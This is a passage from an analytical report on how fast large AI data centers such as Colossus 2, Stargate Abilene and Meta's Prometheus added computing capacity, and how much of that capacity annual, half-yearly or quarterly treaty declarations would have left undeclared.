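Power and cooling are the main reasons to doubt Musk's date. Winer reports that the site already has a total power capacity of about 1,680 megawatts, including cooling, so doubling it would take roughly that much again. Musk posted on 29 November that a new 500-kilovolt connection to TVA's grid would supply almost a gigawatt, but he did not say when. Voltgrid News found no confirmation from TVA. In August, Epoch AI expected the finished site to have about 1,390 megawatts of cooling, though the company could add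 mobile units. A site of 2,490 megawatts would need far more cooling than that.

If Musk is right, the new chips would start up close to a 31 December reference date. If they started a few days after that date, they might not appear in an annual declaration until 31 March 2028.

### Who would declare a shared site?

SpaceX's AI business owns the chips in Colossus 2. An affiliate, MZX Tech, owns the land and the power plant, and many of the turbines belong to a joint venture in which Solaris holds 50.1 percent. SpaceX trains its Grok 5 model at the site and rents capacity to others.

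Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at both Memphis sites, according to SpaceX. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the coding company Cursor signed an agreement in April and trained its Composer model at Colossus 2. In June, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor. Reflection, another AI developer, has rented GB300 chips at Colossus 2 since July for $150 million a month, according to Wccftech.

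An annual declaration describing the cluster on 31 December 2025 would have named xAI as the owner and listed none of these tenants, because the three agreements did not yet exist. On the chemical treaty's calendar, that declaration would have been due on 31 March 2026, by which time SpaceX already owned xAI. Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection would first appear in the declaration due in March 2027. Anthropic's agreement runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so a tenant on similar terms could arrive and leave between two reference dates.

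The owner of the chips is best placed to declare them. SpaceX already needs to know how many chips it has installed to calculate its nameplate compute draw. If tenants also declared chips, the same hardware could appear twice in the register, and if only tenants did, chips waiting for a customer might be missing. Epoch AI defines sites by owner or operator, so its single entry for Colossus 2 stayed usable as tenants changed.

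However, the owner may not know what its customers are doing with the chips. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data under the agreement, and SpaceX probably could not declare Anthropic's training runs. An international agreement that limited large training runs would need a second declaration from each user, stating how much of the site it had used and for how long. It would also have to specify which state reports a foreign tenant's use, because the tenant's government and the host government could each leave the reporting to the other.

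The parties would also have to define the site. SpaceX uses the name Colossus II for data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, and often gives one power figure for Colossus 1 and 2 together. A declaration with only that combined figure would have shown an increase from 0.3 to 0.8 gigawatts during 2025, without showing that nearly all of the increase was at the new site.

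## Stargate: campuses that open one building at a time

Both Colossus sites began with an existing building, but Stargate, a $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI, mostly starts with empty land. President Trump announced the program in January 2025. OpenAI's main partners are the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's records, only one Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was computing in late November 2026. The developer Crusoe puts up the buildings there, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

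### Abilene, building by building

Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings on 31 May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Thirteen months later, on 28 June 2025, Building 1 had its chillers in place, but Epoch AI still counted no operating capacity.

| Date | Buildings in operation | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Days since previous row | Basis for the date |
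|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 31 May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | Start of land clearing |
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 | 483 | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 | 89 | Planned completion date in a state filing |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 | 150 | March image and an April post by Oracle |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 | 110 | Oracle's earnings call |
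| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 52 | Extrapolation from the March image |

The first building took about 16 months. The other seven followed within 401 days.

The last row has the weakest evidence. In March 2026, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September. Building 3 needed roughly seven more months, so Epoch AI assumed Building 8 would too. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call, and Crusoe had said in the spring only that it expected to finish by the end of 2026. The one million figure is therefore an estimate, and the firmest recent figure is 764,000 H100-equivalents in September.

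Oracle's chip deliveries offer a check on the other rows. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) says that Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure* reports that Oracle had delivered more than 96,000 to the site by December 2025, nearly enough for two buildings. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle's co-CEO Clay Magouyrk, who said on the September 2026 call that the company had delivered another 131,000 chips to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. The previous quarter's total must have been about 69,000, so the three figures add up to about 296,000, nearly enough for six buildings.

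By the same arithmetic, Epoch AI's estimate for May seems a little high. Oracle had probably delivered about 165,000 chips by the end of that month, enough for three buildings and part of a fourth. The 131,000 chips that arrived over the summer have the computing capacity of roughly 330,000 H100s, more than all of Colossus 1.

Counting only completed buildings also misses chips that start running earlier. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and OpenAI was already using part of the site in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Oracle ink deal to build massive Stargate data center*. Crusoe (2025) says that construction began in June 2024 and that the first two buildings had power within a year. So some chips were computing about 13 months after land clearing began, three months before Epoch AI counted the first building as fully operational.

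### How phased opening works

The eight buildings are nearly identical. Each covers about 480,000 square feet, supports 103 megawatts of IT power and has its own shell, chillers and fit-out. For Building 2, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) describes the fit-out as four data halls and an office inside a shell with a separate permit. Crusoe also registered Building 3's shell and fit-out separately, at estimated costs of $292 million and $384 million respectively.

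Each building is self-contained, so one can run while the next is still under construction. In Epoch AI's image of 26 September 2025, Building 1 was finished and had cars parked outside, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had a roof.

Crusoe does not seem to have built the later buildings much faster than the first. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 also took about 16 months from land clearing to operation. The intervals in the table are short because construction overlapped. Crusoe began the second phase of six buildings in March 2025, before any chips were running in the first. Abilene took about 29 months, whereas building eight such buildings one after another would have taken more than ten years. Overlapping construction required a much larger workforce, which grew from about 2,000 people a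 day in March 2025 to more than 6,400 in September, according to a fact sheet by Oracle (2025).

The buildings share a power supply. A 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022 could serve the first two. The rest needed a second, one-gigawatt substation, which was still unfinished in January 2026. The site also has a gas-fired plant. A late substation can hold back several finished buildings, which may then open within a few weeks of each other.

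Planned dates give only a rough idea of when a building will open. Crusoe's filings for Building 6 list the end of the fit-out as 26 May 2026 and the end of the shell as 21 December 2026, even though workers would normally finish the walls before installing the racks. Oracle had delivered the building to OpenAI by 10 September, between the two dates.

Observing a campus from outside can also mislead. In April 2026, Stewart and Cottier's *OpenAI Stargate* (Epoch AI, 2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts of total facility power, with four buildings running. They later corrected the figure to 0.3. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in the March image, but on 22 April Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which matches two buildings. One of the few outward signs that buildings 3 and 4 were not fully running was the smaller number of cars beside them.

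### A well-known site with an outdated capacity

The Abilene campus could be found without a declaration. In September 2025, police escorted a crowd of journalists to the half-finished site, where they walked through halls of Nvidia chips and met the companies' chief executives and a US senator, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025).

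An annual declaration that covered construction would also have disclosed Abilene before its first building was fully operational. On the chemical treaty's calendar, an owner who starts clearing land on 1 January, the worst possible starting date, has 454 days to declare the site. Building 1 took 483 days to become fully operational, so the site would have been declared about a month earlier. The first racks, however, arrived after about 13 months, which could have been before the declaration.

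The capacity in the register would have been much less useful. A declaration for 31 December 2024 would have listed two buildings under construction, and Crusoe announced six more in the month the declaration was due. The next year's declaration would have listed two buildings in operation and six under construction if Building 2 opened as planned on 24 December, a week before the reference date. If it opened two weeks late, the declared operating capacity would have been half as large.

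Either way, the entry for 2025 would remain the latest until March 2027, while the campus probably quadrupled. It would list most of Abilene as a building site during the months when, according to Magouyrk, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there. Owners could fix this by declaring their planned capacity if such plans were reliable, but the record at the other Stargate sites is mixed.

### The other Stargate sites

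None of the other seven sites had confirmed operating capacity as of Epoch AI's latest updates, which range from May to November 2026. Epoch AI gives the following dates.

| Site | Construction start | Present capacity | Newest dated observation | Projected first operation |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | 9 June 2025 | 0 | November 2025: two buildings partly built | 1 December 2026 |
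| Shackelford County, Texas | 1 August 2025 | 0 | April 2026: steel frames going up for three buildings | 15 August 2027 |
| Milam County, Texas | 27 September 2025 | 0 | March 2026: steel and roofing on the first building | No separate date; whole site by end of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1 October 2025 | 0 | June 2026: structural work, no finished roofs | No separate date; whole site by end of 2028 |
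| Lordstown, Ohio | 12 October 2025 | 0 | July 2026: roof mostly in place | 1 March 2027 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 4 December 2025 | 0 | March 2026: groundwork for the first building | No separate date; whole site by end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 2 January 2026 | 0 | July 2026: two buildings about half roofed | No separate date; whole site by end of 2028 |

If Epoch AI's projections hold, these sites will together have about 19 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, some 19 times as many as Abilene.

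Four of the sites share a completion date of 31 December 2028, which happens to be a typical reference date. The completion date is mostly a cautious guess. For New Mexico, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year to the end date in a stormwater permit. These campuses will probably open in stages, as Abilene did, so their first halls should start up well before then. At Milam, where SoftBank will own the chips, state filings gave October 2026 for delivery of the first building, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects a date only for the finished site.

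Shackelford is the one site with a projection for every building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that its ten buildings would open between August 2027 and November 2028, with seven running by mid-May 2028. Each would have 140 megawatts of IT power. The first few would hold about 308,000 H100-equivalents each and several later ones about 420,000, presumably because of newer chips. A register that multiplied the number of finished buildings by the capacity of the first would therefore understate the site's computing capacity in the later stages.

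Shackelford's dates have already slipped. In September 2025, Oracle expected delivery of the first building in the second half of 2026. The state filing now gives February 2027, and Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing the equipment. That makes two years from land clearing to first operation, compared with 16 months at Abilene.

Wisconsin shows that a few days can matter even on a slow project. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage announced the campus in October 2025, with four data centers and nearly a gigawatt of computing capacity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They broke ground on 2 January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. An annual declaration for 31 December 2025 would have missed the ground-breaking by two days, and the next would be due on 31 March 2027. Two of the buildings were about half roofed in late July 2026, so at Epoch AI's usual 150 days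 from finished roof to first operation, the first chips might be running by then.

In Michigan, it is hard to say when construction began. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the companies planned to start in early 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* dates the land clearing to 4 December 2025. The builder's formal groundbreaking was not reported until 4 June 2026, in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026). The site belongs in the declaration for 2025 if land clearing counts as construction, but if construction starts with the formal groundbreaking, the owner could leave it out for another year.

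The New Mexico campus is designed to run on natural-gas fuel cells, and problems with the gas supply could delay it by one or two years, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes events outside a party's control (Wheatley, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, 2026). Epoch AI's page dates from July, before that notice, so the end of 2028 now looks optimistic.

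The Lordstown site, a former General Motors plant, may never become a large data center. Baxtel, a data center directory, reports that SoftBank now expects to make equipment there after the city banned new data center proposals. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* recorded active construction on a data center in July and still projects 214 megawatts, so a declaration of sites under construction would have to include Lordstown for now.

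Abu Dhabi is the hardest site to judge. The partners planned to complete the first 200 megawatts in 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects a date of 1 December 2026, which has just passed. But its newest high-resolution image is more than a year old, and its estimate relies on the progress of a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, so the campus could have 253,000 H100-equivalents in operation today or none.

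OpenAI also added a much larger campus in August 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the company leased a site at a former uranium plant in Ohio, with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. The first 800 megawatts of computing capacity, a stage about as large as Abilene, should start up in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032.

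### Changed plans at Abilene

The list of companies at Abilene has changed several times. Oracle originally planned to lease the campus from Crusoe and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI to use, according to Construction Owners' *Crusoe begins second phase of Abilene data center, adding six buildings*. Stargate appears to have taken over that arrangement in 2025, without Microsoft as an intermediary.

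In September 2025, Oracle and OpenAI announced a possible 600-megawatt expansion near the original eight buildings. Land clearing for two more buildings began on 2 November, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation for the fit-out of Building 10 followed on 17 December. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped out. Its head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company had considered expanding Abilene further but had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere (O'Brien 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

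Microsoft took the site instead. On 27 March, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft, with its own gas-fired power plant and two buildings of 336 megawatts of IT power each. Each would have more than three times the power of one of OpenAI's buildings. Crusoe expects to energize the first in mid-2027, and Epoch AI projects that it will be operational that September.

Work at the site had been under way for almost five months before Crusoe named Microsoft. A declaration for 31 December 2025 could have given the correct location and number of buildings, but it would probably have named OpenAI as the future user and Oracle as the owner of the chips. It would have been due on 31 March 2026, four days after Crusoe's announcement, but the owner could have left the old names for another year because the declaration covered the site as of 31 December.

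Epoch AI lists Microsoft's buildings as a separate site, while Crusoe describes a single Abilene site of ten buildings and about 2.1 gigawatts. The same construction would enter a register as a new site or as growth at an existing one, depending on how the register defines a site.

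## Meta Prometheus: computing halls in tent-like structures

Crusoe needed about 16 months to turn bare ground at Abilene into a working building. To save construction time, Meta began putting AI chips into long, fabric-covered halls at its Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, in 2025. These halls are widely known as tents, though Meta's term is "rapid deployment structures".

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists 27 finished or planned buildings at the site, 18 of which are tents. Of the nine conventional buildings, some belong to Meta and at least four to the data-center companies QTS and Vantage.

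### What Meta leaves out

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he did not want to spend "four years to build these concrete buildings", Fast Company reported. The first five buildings on the campus took two to three years each, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. According to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, a tent has an aluminum frame, a waterproof fabric skin and a pitched roof, and is designed to withstand hurricanes. It covers about 125,000 square feet, roughly a quarter the size of a building at Abilene. The power and cooling equipment arrives in prefabricated modules.

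Meta also left out the diesel generators that normally take over when the grid fails. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, found none at the tents and thought Meta might have to stop some computing on the hottest summer days. Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls the design a calculated trade of redundancy for speed. The loss of reliability is hard to quantify without outage figures from Meta. Outages are probably tolerable for training, because engineers can restart an interrupted run from a saved copy. They would be a bigger problem for Instagram and WhatsApp, which also run on the New Albany campus.

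The tents now running get their electricity from a gas plant called Socrates South, which provides some of the missing backup. The plant has 30 generating units totaling about 307 megawatts but may deliver only 200, so several units can fail before the tents lose power. Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* also reports 45 battery containers beside it. But the plant has no connection to the public grid, so the grid cannot take over if the whole plant stops.

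### Growth in conventional buildings and in tents

Epoch AI has published two versions of the site's history. The earlier one dates from mid-2026 and the revised one from October.

| Date | H100-equivalents, earlier version | H100-equivalents, revised version | IT power, revised (MW) | Buildings in operation, revised version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20 September 2025 | 0 | No figure | No figure | Possibly one conventional building |
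| 14 October 2025 | 92,000 | 87,000 | 76 | Building 1 newly in operation |
| 18 January 2026 | 410,000 | 419,000 | 368 | Six conventional |
| 12 March 2026 | 490,000 | 419,000 | 368 | Six conventional |
| 18 May 2026 | 680,000 | 419,000 | 368 | Six conventional |
| 31 August 2026 | – | 536,000 | 471 | Six conventional, four tents |
| 30 November 2026 (projected) | – | 770,000 | 676 | Six conventional, twelve tents |

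The site gained 332,000 H100-equivalents in the 96 days to 18 January 2026, more than all of Colossus 1. All of that growth came from conventional buildings, not tents. These buildings were completed at about the same time, but work on some of them had begun years before. Meta started clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 in April 2022 and took 42 months to complete Building 1.

The earlier version greatly overestimated the site's growth in the spring. On 28 May, Epoch AI ranked Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. The revised figure for that time is 419,000, which would have put Prometheus well behind Amazon's New Carlisle site. Epoch AI probably counted finished tents as operating ones. According to the revised version, the southern tents looked structurally complete in May but were not yet running.

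Infrared drone video provided better evidence on 31 August. The roof vents of four tents were bright with heat, while those of the two tents next to them were not. Turbines with 139 megawatts of capacity also appeared to be running at Socrates South. That is 69 percent of the plant's rated output, close to the 67 percent of tents (four of six) with hot vents.

The number of chips inside the tents is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that each tent has about 26 megawatts of IT power and 29,000 H100-equivalents. With the usual allowance for cooling, six tents would need 200 megawatts, which is exactly the rating of one Socrates plant. Epoch may therefore have worked backward from the plant's rating, in which case a half-filled tent would get the same estimate as a full one.

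Epoch AI's current ranking lists Prometheus at 770,000 H100-equivalents, the figure it had projected for 30 November. Epoch AI assumed that eight more tents would start up by then. The latest observation used for the projection, from 8 September, showed all the turbines in place at the second plant, Socrates North, but none running. The latest figure based on observation is therefore 536,000.

A Measured AI article with satellite imagery from May 2026 reported that Meta had already installed more than 500 megawatts of AI computing. Epoch AI's revised figure for that month is 368 megawatts. Measured AI may have counted chips in tents that had no power yet, or its figure may include cooling.

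Prometheus would also be awkward to enter in a register. It runs the full length of a business park, and the two Socrates plants are about 4.5 miles apart. Google has a large AI campus across the road from Meta's main one. If each building's operator filed its own declaration, Meta, QTS and Vantage would each report part of what Meta uses as a single cluster.

### Finished tents without power

Meta put up the tents quickly on open land, whereas xAI avoided building shells in Memphis by taking over existing buildings. Land clearing for Meta's northern group began by 1 June 2025, and one tent there had a complete roof by 14 October, 135 days later. The next batch probably went faster. Five northern tents had roofs on 18 January 2026, and Epoch AI saw work on a new section on 12 March. By 5 May, Cleanview counted ten apparently complete tents in a satellite image. The five additional shells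 therefore took at most 107 days, and possibly less than eight weeks.

Cleanview, citing city permits, writes that Meta began building five tents between April and June 2026. The year should probably be 2025, because Patel and colleagues described Meta's tents in July 2025 and Epoch AI saw power or cooling equipment beside five of them in January 2026. If so, the first tents still took 14 to 17 months from the start of construction to operation, about as long as a building at Abilene.

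The delay was in the power supply. Each group of six tents depends on its own gas plant.

| Tents | State of the shells | Gas plant | Start of plant construction | Start of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six in the south | Five structurally complete by May 2026 | Socrates South, 200 MW | June 2025 | Four by 31 August 2026, two projected for November 2026 |
| Six in the north | Five roofed by January 2026 | Socrates North, 200 MW | September 2025 | Projected for November 2026 |
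| Six more in the north | Complete by August 2026 | Socrates the Younger, 250 MW | After approval in June 2026 | Projected for July 2028 |

If the northern tent that had a roof in October 2025 starts up on the projected date, it will have been roofed for 412 days, compared with Epoch AI's usual 150. The last six tents could stand empty for almost two years, though Epoch calls its start-up date for them conservative.

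Socrates South was built quickly for a power plant. *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity* (Fisher and Abi-Nader, 2026) counts 17 months from the first filing with the Ohio Power Siting Board, which licenses the state's power plants, to operation, including about 14 months of construction. Fisher and Abi-Nader campaign for off-grid power and present the plant as a success for it, but their dates come from the board's records. They compare its three months of permitting with a typical 7.4 years for gas projects that join the regional grid. They also say the plant was delivering 200 megawatts at the end of August, which is more than the drone video suggests.

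Meta also obtained some extra grid power. The local utility, AEP Ohio, had built a substation for a chip factory that Intel then postponed. Measured AI describes an interim deal, lasting until the end of 2028, that gives Meta up to 120 megawatts from that substation starting in March 2026 and up to 250 starting in April, over four temporary lines. It does not say which buildings use this power. If any went to the tents, some tents could have started operating before August without Epoch AI noticing.

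The siting board approved another gas plant, Socrates the Younger, in June 2026, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* (2026). A further plant, of 500 megawatts, had a public hearing scheduled for 6 October, according to Becker's *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (2026), an appeal to oppose the plant.

Outside observers could not easily tell from a finished shell at Prometheus when computing would begin. The application for the Socrates South power plant was more useful because it was on file 17 months before the plant ran. But such applications give warning only when a company has to build a new power supply. A company with spare power capacity at a site could put up a tent there and fill it much sooner.

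### Meta's other fast sites

Four other Meta sites seem to have grown even more suddenly. In Epoch AI's records, each went from zero to between 173,000 and 216,000 H100-equivalents in three months or less.

| Site | Land clearing | Last date at zero | Estimated opening | Days between | H100-equivalents at opening | Basis for the opening date |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Temple, Texas | April 2022 | 15 November 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 24 | 173,000 | Reported activity under an air permit |
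| Kuna, Idaho | July 2022 | 15 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 78 | 173,000 | Expected electricity demand in a utility case |
| Jeffersonville, Indiana | February 2024 | 6 March 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 90 | 203,000 | Assumed three months after the last image |
| Rosemount, Minnesota | February 2024 | 21 March 2026 | 19 June 2026 | 90 | 216,000 | Assumed three months after the last image |

These intervals do not measure construction time, because the buildings and their cooling equipment already looked complete from outside on each "last date at zero". Jeffersonville and Rosemount each took about 28 months from land clearing to the estimated opening, Temple 44 and Kuna 47.

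None of the four opening dates comes from an image of a working data center. For Jeffersonville and Rosemount, the interval is exactly 90 days because Epoch AI's *Meta Jeffersonville* and *Meta Rosemount* add three months to the date of the last image. For Kuna, Epoch AI's *Meta Kuna* relies on a state utility decision in which Meta's demand was expected to outgrow its existing solar supply in June.

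Kuna is the only one of the four whose opening Meta has clearly confirmed. KIVI-TV's *Inside Meta's new Kuna data center built for AI* reports two buildings in service after four years of construction. In *Meta's $1.2B Data Center In Kuna, Idaho, Goes Live*, published on 4 September, Oladimeji (2026) reports that a Meta vice president called Kuna the company's second "AI-optimized facility" when announcing the launch. If Temple was the first, Jeffersonville and Rosemount may not have opened in June, although Meta may count its facilities differently.

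The Temple date is better supported but still uncertain. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* bases it on a report that activity under the site's air permit for emergency diesel generators started on 9 December 2025. The same filing listed 1 March 2026 as the planned completion date. A 31 December reference date would fall between the two, so Temple's 173,000 H100-equivalents could have entered an annual register either in March 2026 or a year later. A tent without diesel generators would not leave this kind of record.

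The first buildings to open at these sites appear to be conventional. Two of the projects were slow partly because Meta changed its design. At Temple, it demolished a half-built data center in 2023 to make room for a new type suited to AI, and at Kuna it paused work for a redesign.

In an image from February 2026, Temple's third building was only an outline on the ground, with dimensions similar to those of the structures at Prometheus. Epoch AI estimates that it added 26 megawatts and about 29,000 H100-equivalents, the same as one tent in New Albany, and dates its opening to 30 September, 218 days after the image. That date comes from the planned completion date in a state filing, so the building may have opened later. If it was on time, Meta went from an outline to a working hall in about half the time the first Prometheus tents took, on a campus that already had power. Construction would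 then have started and finished between two 31 December reference dates, and no annual declaration would have listed the building as under construction.

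## How much computing capacity each reporting schedule would have missed

A declared figure is oldest just before the next declaration arrives, when its age equals the reporting interval plus the filing delay. For a calendar-year declaration due on 15 May, that is 500 days (365 plus 135), or about sixteen and a half months. On the chemical treaty's calendar, it is 455 days. A quarterly figure due 60 days after the quarter ends can be about 150 days old, which is longer than the 122 days xAI took to build Colossus 1.

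The capacity missed on each day is the capacity in operation minus the latest declared capacity, calculated below for three schedules. The annual schedule has a reference date of 31 December and a filing deadline of 31 March. The half-yearly schedule adds a reference date of 30 June, and the quarterly schedule also adds 31 March and 30 September. Both allow 60 days for filing after each reference date, as the Additional Protocol does for quarterly export reports. The calculations assume that owners declare only operating capacity, report it honestly and file on the last permitted day. Capacities and dates are Epoch AI's estimates, and each estimate is assumed to hold until the next one.

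### Colossus 2, one declaration at a time

The table shows, in thousands of H100-equivalents, how Colossus 2 would have appeared under the annual and quarterly schedules. Each row is a day when the site or a declaration on file changed.

| Date | In operation | Annual declaration on file | Undeclared, annual | Quarterly declaration on file | Undeclared, quarterly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 October 2025 | 278 | 0 | 278 | 0 | 278 |
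| 1 March 2026 | 278 | 0 | 278 | 278 | 0 |
| 31 March 2026 | 278 | 278 | 0 | 278 | 0 |
| 6 April 2026 | 556 | 278 | 278 | 278 | 278 |
| 15 June 2026 | 1,112 | 278 | 834 | 278 | 834 |
| 29 August 2026 | 1,112 | 278 | 834 | 1,112 | 0 |
| 28 October 2026 | 1,475 | 278 | 1,197 | 1,112 | 363 |

The annual declaration for 2025 would have arrived on 31 March 2026 and been correct for six days. By 6 April, the site had twice the declared capacity.

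A quarterly declaration for 31 March would also have given 278,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI dates the second cluster to 6 April. The owner would have filed it on 30 May. By 15 June, 16 days later, the site had four times the declared capacity. From then until the next quarterly declaration arrived 75 days later, quarterly reporting would have missed 834,000 H100-equivalents, as much as annual reporting.

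At this site, half-yearly reporting would have missed the same amount of capacity as quarterly reporting every day, because the additional quarterly declarations, for the ends of September and March, would each have repeated the figure from three months before.

### Four sites under three schedules

The next table gives the largest undeclared capacity at each site up to 5 December 2026, in H100-equivalents. The figures in parentheses are the largest that could have gone undeclared if the reference dates had fallen at the worst time for that site.

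| Site | Annual | Half-yearly | Quarterly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colossus 1 | 200,000 (276,000) | 200,000 (200,000) | 100,000 (100,000) |
| Colossus 2 | 1,197,000 (1,475,000) | 834,000 (1,197,000) | 834,000 (919,000) |
| Abilene | 764,000 (1,019,000) | 510,000 (764,000) | 510,000 (510,000) |
| Prometheus | 449,000 (536,000) | 419,000 (449,000) | 419,000 (419,000) |

If the dates for annual reporting had fallen badly, each of the four sites could have grown from nothing to its largest observed size before any declaration listed it as operating. A reference date of 31 December would have worked fairly well for three of them. It came ten weeks after Colossus 2 opened, one week after Abilene's second building opened and eleven weeks after Prometheus's first building opened, so the declarations for 2025 would have listed at least some capacity at each site.

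Quarterly reporting would have reduced the largest gap by half at Colossus 1, by about a third at Colossus 2 and Abilene, and by only 7 percent at Prometheus. The reduction at Prometheus was small because its first building opened on 14 October 2025, two weeks after the 30 September reference date. The declaration for that date would have listed no capacity and would still have been the latest on 18 January, when Epoch AI found six buildings in operation. All 419,000 H100-equivalents would have stayed undeclared until 1 March.

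Quarterly reporting would have left less capacity undeclared than annual reporting. At Colossus 2, the average undeclared capacity from the first day of operation to 5 December 2026 would have been 541,000 H100-equivalents under annual reporting and 322,000 under quarterly reporting, which is 40 percent lower. The reduction would have been 39 percent at Abilene and 50 percent at Prometheus. At Colossus 1 it would have been 59 percent, counted up to 31 March 2026, when even annual reporting would have caught up. Part of each reduction comes from the shorter filing delay under quarterly reporting.

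Prometheus may already exceed its declared capacity by more than the table shows. If the eight tents that Epoch AI expected to start up by 30 November did so, annual reporting is now missing 683,000 H100-equivalents there.

### How far the results depend on uncertain dates

Epoch AI expects that, about 80 percent of the time, its dates for record-holding sites are within three months of the truth and its capacity estimates are within a factor of 1.3. For other sites, the margins are six months and a factor of 1.5. Quarterly declarations are three months apart, so even small errors in the dates can move a cluster from one declaration to the next.

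At Colossus 2, the second cluster may have started up before the 6 April image. If it was running by 31 March, the quarterly declaration would have listed 556,000 H100-equivalents instead of 278,000, and the gap in June would have been a third smaller. The gap could also have been larger. If the site had reached 1.1 million on 1 July, as Epoch AI forecast in June, the declaration for 30 June would have listed 556,000 and remained the latest until 29 November. The largest gap under quarterly reporting would then have been 919,000, in November.

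The Abilene result depends on when Buildings 7 and 8 opened, which Epoch AI estimates was 1 November. On that date, the latest quarterly declaration would have been the one for 30 June, which would have listed four buildings. If the two buildings opened in December instead, the declaration for 30 September, listing six buildings, would already have been on file, and the largest quarterly gap would have been 255,000, half the figure in the table.

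Revisions to the data can change these estimates considerably. On Epoch AI's earlier figures, quarterly reporting would have missed 668,000 H100-equivalents at Prometheus for two days in late May. On the revised figures, it would never have missed more than 419,000 there.

The date of the Prometheus expansion matters more under annual reporting. Five buildings went into operation between the images of 14 October and 18 January, and most of that period fell in 2025. If all five were running by 31 December, the annual declaration would have listed 419,000 H100-equivalents instead of 87,000, and the amount missing from it in autumn 2026 would have been 117,000 instead of 449,000.

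xAI and Epoch AI disagree about when Colossus 1 reached 200,000 chips, but this doesn't affect any of the largest gaps.

The rule for what to count can matter as much as the dates. SpaceX's figures for installed chips suggest that Colossus 2 had about two clusters' worth of chips in the building at the end of 2025, and perhaps three by 31 March 2026. A quarterly declaration of *installed* chips would then have listed roughly 834,000 H100-equivalents on 31 March and missed about 278,000 in June, a third of the gap under a rule that counted only operating chips. An annual declaration of installed chips would have missed about 556,000. (SpaceX rounds its power figures to a tenth of a gigawatt, which is nearly half a cluster, so these numbers are rough.)

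The annual results are more robust than the others. All four sites grew from first operation to their latest capacity in 321 to 401 days, well within the 455 days that can pass before an annual declaration reports new capacity, so an error of a few weeks would not change the results.

### A formula for the missing share

The four cases depend on where the reference dates happened to fall. A simpler calculation assumes steady growth. If capacity doubles every *d* months, then *a* months ago it was 2^(−a/d) of what it is today. A declaration that is *a* months old therefore misses this share of the present capacity:

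missing share = 1 − 2^(−a/d)

For the largest single site, *d* is about seven months. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the record-holding data centers since August 2024 and found growth of 3.3 times a year. The revised history no longer supports two of those records, both held by Prometheus, but the growth rate is similar without them. The record doubled every 6.7 months on average between Colossus 1 in September 2024 (100,000 H100-equivalents) and Colossus 2 in October 2026 (1,475,000).

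The table also applies the formula to the world's total computing capacity, which now doubles about every 8.7 months, and to the record for electrical power at a single site, which has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

| Age of the figure | Largest site, computing capacity | World total, computing capacity | Largest site, power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two weeks | 4% | 4% | 3% |
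| 3 months | 26% | 21% | 19% |
| 5 months (oldest quarterly figure) | 39% | 33% | 29% |
| 8 months (oldest half-yearly figure) | 55% | 47% | 43% |
| 12 months | 70% | 62% | 56% |
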